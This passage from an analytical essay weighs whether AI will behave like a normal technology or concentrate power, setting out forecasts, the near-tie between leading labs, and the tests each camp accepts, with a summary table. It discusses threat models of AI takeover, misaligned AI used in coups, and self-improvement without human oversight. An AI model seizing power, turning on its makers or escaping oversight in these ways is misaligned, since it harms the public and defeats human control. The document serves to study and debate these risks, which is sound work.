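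Patel thinks research on AI is unusually easy to automate, by contrast with mathematics. AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, but critics such as Toby Ord saw little evidence that it could ask profound new questions. Lacking that ability is a serious shortcoming for mathematicians, who want to understand new ideas as well as prove old conjectures. Patel argues that AI companies mostly care whether a new training method works, so a system that tirelessly combines known ideas and tests them could be enough.

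The analogy is weaker for testing. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a new training method requires training a model, and some methods show their benefit only in large runs. So if Patel is right, a shortage of good ideas is less likely to stop the feedback, but a shortage of chips remains a serious limit. Anthropic also lists chip production and electricity among the things that could slow progress, although it considers a stall unlikely.

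### Forecasts in November 2026

Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even the lower probability calls for a plan.

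The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also thinks superintelligence could arrive very soon. He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Narayanan, by contrast, doesn't think Anthropic's data imply that an explosion is close. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar disagreement at a July 2025 workshop, where some experts saw AI research by AI as a source of major strategic surprise and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

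These forecasts are not independent, since Patel and Davidson both cite METR's work at Anthropic, and most of the key evidence for that work is secret. The forecasts are also mainly about when AI will become extremely capable, not who will control it. Christiano's warning is largely about AI itself taking power, which would be a disaster for the leading companies too. A short timeline supports the concentration reading only if one company, or a few, would reach that level of capability well before anyone else.

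### The near-tie at the frontier

There is little public evidence that one company has moved far ahead of the others. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, that was a lead of about four months. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

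If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025 while OpenAI continued at 14 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 14 points on OpenAI within a year. Starting from behind could have hidden that gain, but OpenAI more likely accelerated too, since it also uses AI heavily in its research. As in the two-lab example, two companies with similar feedback and resources should stay close together, however fast both are moving.

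The near-tie is therefore good evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but much weaker evidence against a small group leaving everyone else behind. So far the group's lead hasn't grown when measured in months, since open-weight models trailed by about as long at the end of 2026 as at the start. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability.

Public scores also don't show how close the companies' internal models are. Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models than the ones Epoch tested, and either could be well ahead of the other. If a company began to pull ahead by using its best models for its own research, the first signs would probably appear in the kind of internal data that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

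## What each camp says would change its mind

Members of both camps have said publicly what would count against their views. Narayanan and Kapoor have done so most often. Most of their tests concern how fast AI will change the world, as does the essay they wrote with the *AI 2027* team in November 2025.

### What the two teams agreed on

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly differed. To everyone's surprise, they failed. Carlini then drafted a list of what both sides believed, and the others revised it until it represented their views. Because the two theories predict much the same events over the next few years, it will be hard to tell from those years which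 theory is right.

The essay depends on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. It would learn new tasks, work unsupervised and coordinate with copies of itself. Until strong AGI exists, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. For example, they expect that if AI automates one part of AI research, another part will limit the pace, so progress will speed up but not dramatically.

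The essay concedes that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is the clearest statement by either team of what would prove it wrong, but it has two loopholes. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, and if it came gradually by that route, they might still find their framework helpful. The test also requires deployment, so it might not be met if a company built strong AGI and let only its own staff use it, although this is close to what Forethought fears most.

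The essay has no matching statement of what would make the *AI 2027* view fail. It does give the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI, which were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. A median of 2035 leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so an uneventful 2030 would be only mild evidence against Lifland. The team does change its mind, however. In April 2025 its medians were two to four years earlier, and it moved them later partly because of events. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which revises the AI Futures Model, reports slightly shorter timelines.

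The teams also jointly forecast that AI might beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, consider such tests a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both teams expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

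That last forecast already looks doubtful, since in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician's role makes it debatable whether Claude worked "independently", and proving an old conjecture is different from making a discovery in a laboratory. If the forecast fails, it will embarrass both teams, but Narayanan and Kapoor more, because the *AI 2027* team wrote that they agreed with this part of the list "only barely".

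None of the essay's eleven points is about who would own or direct strong AGI. The closest is an agreement that rapid secret progress inside a company would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. The normal-technology view could therefore turn out to be wrong while power stayed spread out, if many competing companies sold strong AGI to everyone. It could also remain correct for decades while three companies came to dominate the economy.

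### What would count as recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor also name recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a danger to their theory, conceding in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". But in the main text they restate the thesis to cover self-improving AI too, on the grounds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. So RSI would make them less confident but wouldn't settle the matter. The *AI 2027* side treats RSI as a central point of disagreement, while Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't one for them.

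In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan set a broader condition. He called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He then described two extremes of what a company might mean by that term. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search"; hyperparameter search is the long-established practice of having a computer try different settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI.

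Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement falls between these, and requires a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. One company could achieve that while still borrowing ideas from thousands of outside researchers. Anthropic could then announce recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan could reasonably answer that the more important kind hadn't happened.

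Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "We are not there yet". METR later found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't change Anthropic's conclusion, because people were still directing the work. Salvaggio adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares to the public when it came out. That is a reason to want a second assessment, though METR did say its estimate of AI's contribution was very uncertain.

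Narayanan gave a clearer threshold in his comments on Anthropic's chart of research led by Claude. He expects no sudden break as long as people still do the work between tasks. "Full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) is where "this balance of agency can break", he wrote. He considers such a closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

This is one of his few tests that bear directly on power. The people who do the work between tasks can also object to it, leak it or refuse to continue. If AI did that work too, an AI company's chief executive would need far fewer people's cooperation. Forethought makes the same argument about soldiers and officials.

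### The tests Narayanan accepted from Cotra

Narayanan's most practical tests come from *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his April 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra. Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries about very fast progress. She suggested several possible observations and asked whether they would change his mind.

One was a general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights without special setup and that people would want to use. He said it would "definitely be a big shift", because developers would have overcome half a dozen separate barriers within a year or two. With a few weeks left, there is no clear sign that anyone has overcome them. In July, Narayanan still thought an agent could meet only two of three conditions: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without supervision. In Rabanser and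 colleagues' tests, models often failed at tasks they had just completed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) also reports that models struggle with complex real-world work. It discusses, among other evidence, a real café and a shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

A good assistant would have counted against Narayanan, but the lack of one hardly counts against the people he disagrees with. In the joint essay, the *AI 2027* team wrote that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Cotra had a further reason to discount the lack of an assistant, because she feared that companies would put most of their effort into automating AI research and leave products like this until much better AI made them easy to build.

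Cotra also asked about an agent that was reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect high costs to last, but he had seen nothing to suggest that using more compute with existing methods would make agents reliable. The reliability study found little improvement in consistency, but it measured only ordinary models. Someone could now test what a team can achieve with an unlimited budget.

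Narayanan thinks real-world experience sets a speed limit on AI development, because agents have to learn from mistakes made in real organisations. He said evidence that training on games or simulations carries over to open-ended work would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". One of his examples is an AI that learns, almost entirely in the laboratory, to interview a client and draft an effective legal complaint. Cotra pointed out that such evidence would be hard to judge, because outsiders don't know what companies train their models on. A model might seem to have transferred a skill from games when it had practised on thousands of legal interviews.

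The most important test for the distribution of power is whether AI systems gain wide authority inside AI companies. Cotra imagined outsiders seeing them lead teams, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be strong evidence and would "substantially change my views" on much of what they had discussed. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. That is a step toward what Cotra described, but leading supervised research is different from controlling budgets.

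Narayanan responded to that estimate by predicting that even full automation of tasks would cause no break. Critics might accuse him of changing what would prove him wrong, which isn't quite fair because his 2026 prediction was about tasks, while the scenario he responded to in 2025 was about authority. But if Anthropic or OpenAI began letting AI approve spending or assign work to people, he would have to say whether this was what he had meant.

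Narayanan also said that if better AI shifted the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, he would be persuaded that some level of capability might be too dangerous to develop without precautions. In 2025 he saw no such evidence. Since then, Claude Mythos has shown a clear jump in its ability to exploit software flaws, and defenders have struggled to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. But defenders got Mythos first, and nobody has the measurement Narayanan asked for, which would pit automated attackers against automated defenders and track which side was gaining.

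### What might reassure people who fear concentration

The camp that thinks AI concentrates power has said less about what would change its mind. The most useful source is the part of 80,000 Hours' profile that lists ways its argument could be wrong. The list has no dates or thresholds, and 80,000 Hours offers the items as possibilities, not as formal tests.

One possibility is that important abilities, such as persuasion or AI research, have a low ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, so both camps should learn from the same experiments. Davidson already has. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, his 2025 interview with Filan, he said that early studies of AI persuasion had surprised him and made him think AI might be very good at political manoeuvring. One of those studies compared AI with people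 who post arguments on Reddit.

AI has since beaten champion debaters, which makes a very low limit on persuasion unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that their prediction was mainly about teams of trained people with simple software tools, and the debaters argued alone. Nobody seems to have tested such teams at persuasion.

Weak feedback from automated research is probably the most important item on the list. 80,000 Hours says that if the feedback is weak, no developer could gain and keep a big lead. The evidence from Anthropic points to some feedback but doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden make forecasts that could be checked against later events. They expect AI to fully automate AI research at some point. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would then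 fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

These odds would make a fast year much more informative than a slow one. Suppose a sceptic gives the three-year jump only a 5% chance, Davidson and Houlden give it 60%, and an observer starts out equally confident in both forecasts. If the jump happens, the observer should become about 92% confident in Davidson and Houlden's forecast, because they had put the chance of a jump at 12 times the sceptic's figure. If the jump doesn't happen, the observer should still be about 30% confident in their forecast, because they had put the chance of no jump at 40%. The test can't begin until AI has fully automated the research, which hasn't happened at Anthropic.

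80,000 Hours also imagines a boom in the number of frontier companies. That could happen if progress came to depend less on expensive training and more on compute for running models, which developers can buy gradually. Many more companies now make models, but few newcomers have reached the very top. A boom wouldn't fully reassure Forethought, because its argument doesn't depend on one company leading.

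Regulation might also be enough. 80,000 Hours notes that voters, journalists and most powerful people would lose from extreme concentration, so they have reason to resist it if they can tell what is going on. Laws would have to spread the gains from automation and prevent people from misusing large AI workforces. So far the White House accord is voluntary, and the courts have disagreed about how far the government may go in punishing an AI company.

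The last item on the list is fear that AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't reliably pursue the goals its makers or users want. 80,000 Hours suggests this fear could keep power distributed, because companies would deploy less AI and a would-be dictator might worry that it would turn on him. But less deployment can also concentrate power. Anthropic and OpenAI staff have debated keeping their strongest models internal, which would leave the best AI with fewer people. Davidson's interview shows that the fear might not stop a would-be dictator either. A president would be unwise to rely on military AI he knew was misaligned, but he could still use it to seize power if he wrongly believed it was loyal.

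### Davidson's warning signs

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, the interviewer asked Davidson what people should track. He said, "I don't think I have an amazing answer", but named several indicators. He would watch the gaps between the leading companies and between them and open models, and whether companies share their best abilities with the public or at least with several trusted institutions. He would also watch AI companies' wealth, the automation of government and the armed forces, and how well courts and legislators can see how people use dangerous AI. He also included the usual measures of free elections and a free press.

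Some of the signs on Davidson's list are encouraging, since the two leading companies are nearly level and open-weight models have stayed a few months behind. Others are not, since the strongest models are internal and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about them. Davidson didn't say what size of gap would worry or reassure him, so both camps can cite the list as support.

He described a "phase shift" at the point where AI can fully replace people in governments and armies. Until then, a leader still needs human helpers, even if AI makes them far more productive. He also guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was around 10% over 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. He said he wouldn't see a risk over five years if not for the possibility of an intelligence explosion, so clear evidence that automated research was running into firm limits should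 make him much less worried about the near future.

### Where the tests stand

The table lists the tests that named people have stated or accepted. Meeting any of the first seven would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and meeting any of the last five would count against the view that AI concentrates power.

| Test and who stated it | What would meet it | December 2026 | Do opponents accept it? |
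|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI within a decade (Asterisk) | AI that matches top people at nearly everything, in use by about 2035 | Not met | Yes, the *AI 2027* team co-wrote it |
| Recursive self-improvement (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*) | AI that builds its own successor without people | Not met | Yes, but definitions differ |
| General assistant (Cotra and Narayanan) | Reliable email and bookings without special setup by the end of 2026 | No clear sign of it | Only if it succeeds |
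| Reliable agent at any price (Cotra and Narayanan) | Dependable shopping or event planning, however costly | Apparently untested | Cotra proposed it |
| Transfer from simulations (Cotra and Narayanan) | A real-world skill learned mostly in the laboratory | Unknown, as training data are secret | Cotra proposed it |
| Wide authority inside AI companies (Cotra and Narayanan) | AI that leads teams and controls money | Not met on public evidence, but closer | Cotra proposed it |
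| Attackers gain from better AI (Cotra and Narayanan) | A measured shift against defenders | Mixed evidence, no good measure | Cotra asked for such evidence |
| Low ceiling on key abilities (80,000 Hours) | AI stops improving at persuasion or AI research | Looks unlikely | Yes, Narayanan and Kapoor predict limits on persuasion |
| Weak research feedback (80,000 Hours) | Automated research brings little lasting acceleration | Open | Partly, as they also rely on limits outside the laboratory |
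| More frontier companies (80,000 Hours) | Many companies with equally powerful AI | Not met at the very top | Probably, since they want more competition |
| Effective regulation (80,000 Hours) | Laws that share gains and prevent misuse | Too early to tell | Yes, they also rely on institutions |
| No intelligence explosion (Future of Life Institute Podcast) | Five years pass without one | Open | Yes, they expect this |

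The two camps agree most about the authority AI has inside the companies that make it. Narayanan said this would change his mind, and Davidson calls AI's skill at AI research probably the most important thing to watch. Both want more transparency, and the joint essay also recommends it. Outsiders know less about this authority than about almost anything else in the table.

### Claims that could survive almost anything

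Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are very hard to refute. They admit in their guide that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they say a new breakthrough shouldn't make readers more sceptical of it. The word "discontinuity" has the same weakness, because the keynote doesn't specify how large or sudden a change would have to be. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the label "normal" would cover some highly abnormal outcomes, since Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a growing share of human work.

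The two deserve credit for saying that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and for making concrete predictions alongside their general theory. They are also turning their system for testing agents into an early warning of when AI becomes capable enough to transform particular fields. In a more direct test, Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that humans have solved in work not yet published. The agents have shown limited creativity and judgement so far, but Narayanan doesn't base his argument on this because he thinks they could soon improve.

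The vaguest claim on the concentration side is 80,000 Hours' statement that the probability of extreme concentration is "high enough to be very concerning". It gives no number, so the claim could still be true if power stayed spread out. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of a coup within thirty years is clearer but still hard to refute. Thirty years without a coup would hardly count against it, because he already thinks that outcome is 90% likely.

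Several others have offered no obvious test of their views. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration carefully, but their definition doesn't specify what would show that it isn't coming. The EuroSafeAI researcher's post is meant to map the problem, not forecast it. On the other side, Naam's claims about short leads are easy to check, but he doesn't seem to have said how long a lead would have to last to change his mind. Microsoft's open letter argues for a policy and names no result that would make its signatories reconsider.

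Two stricter tests follow from the camps' arguments, although nobody in either camp appears to have proposed them. If AI did most of the research at a leading company for a whole year, and the best open-weight models could still handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could, as they can now, that would be strong evidence against the claim that feedback turns small leads into large ones. If a company announced an important ability but kept the model to itself, and no rival matched that ability for a year, about three times the recent lag of open-weight models, Naam and Kapoor would have to explain why rivals had not caught up as quickly as they expected. Outsiders could run the second test with public information, but the first would require companies to report honestly how much of their research AI was doing.
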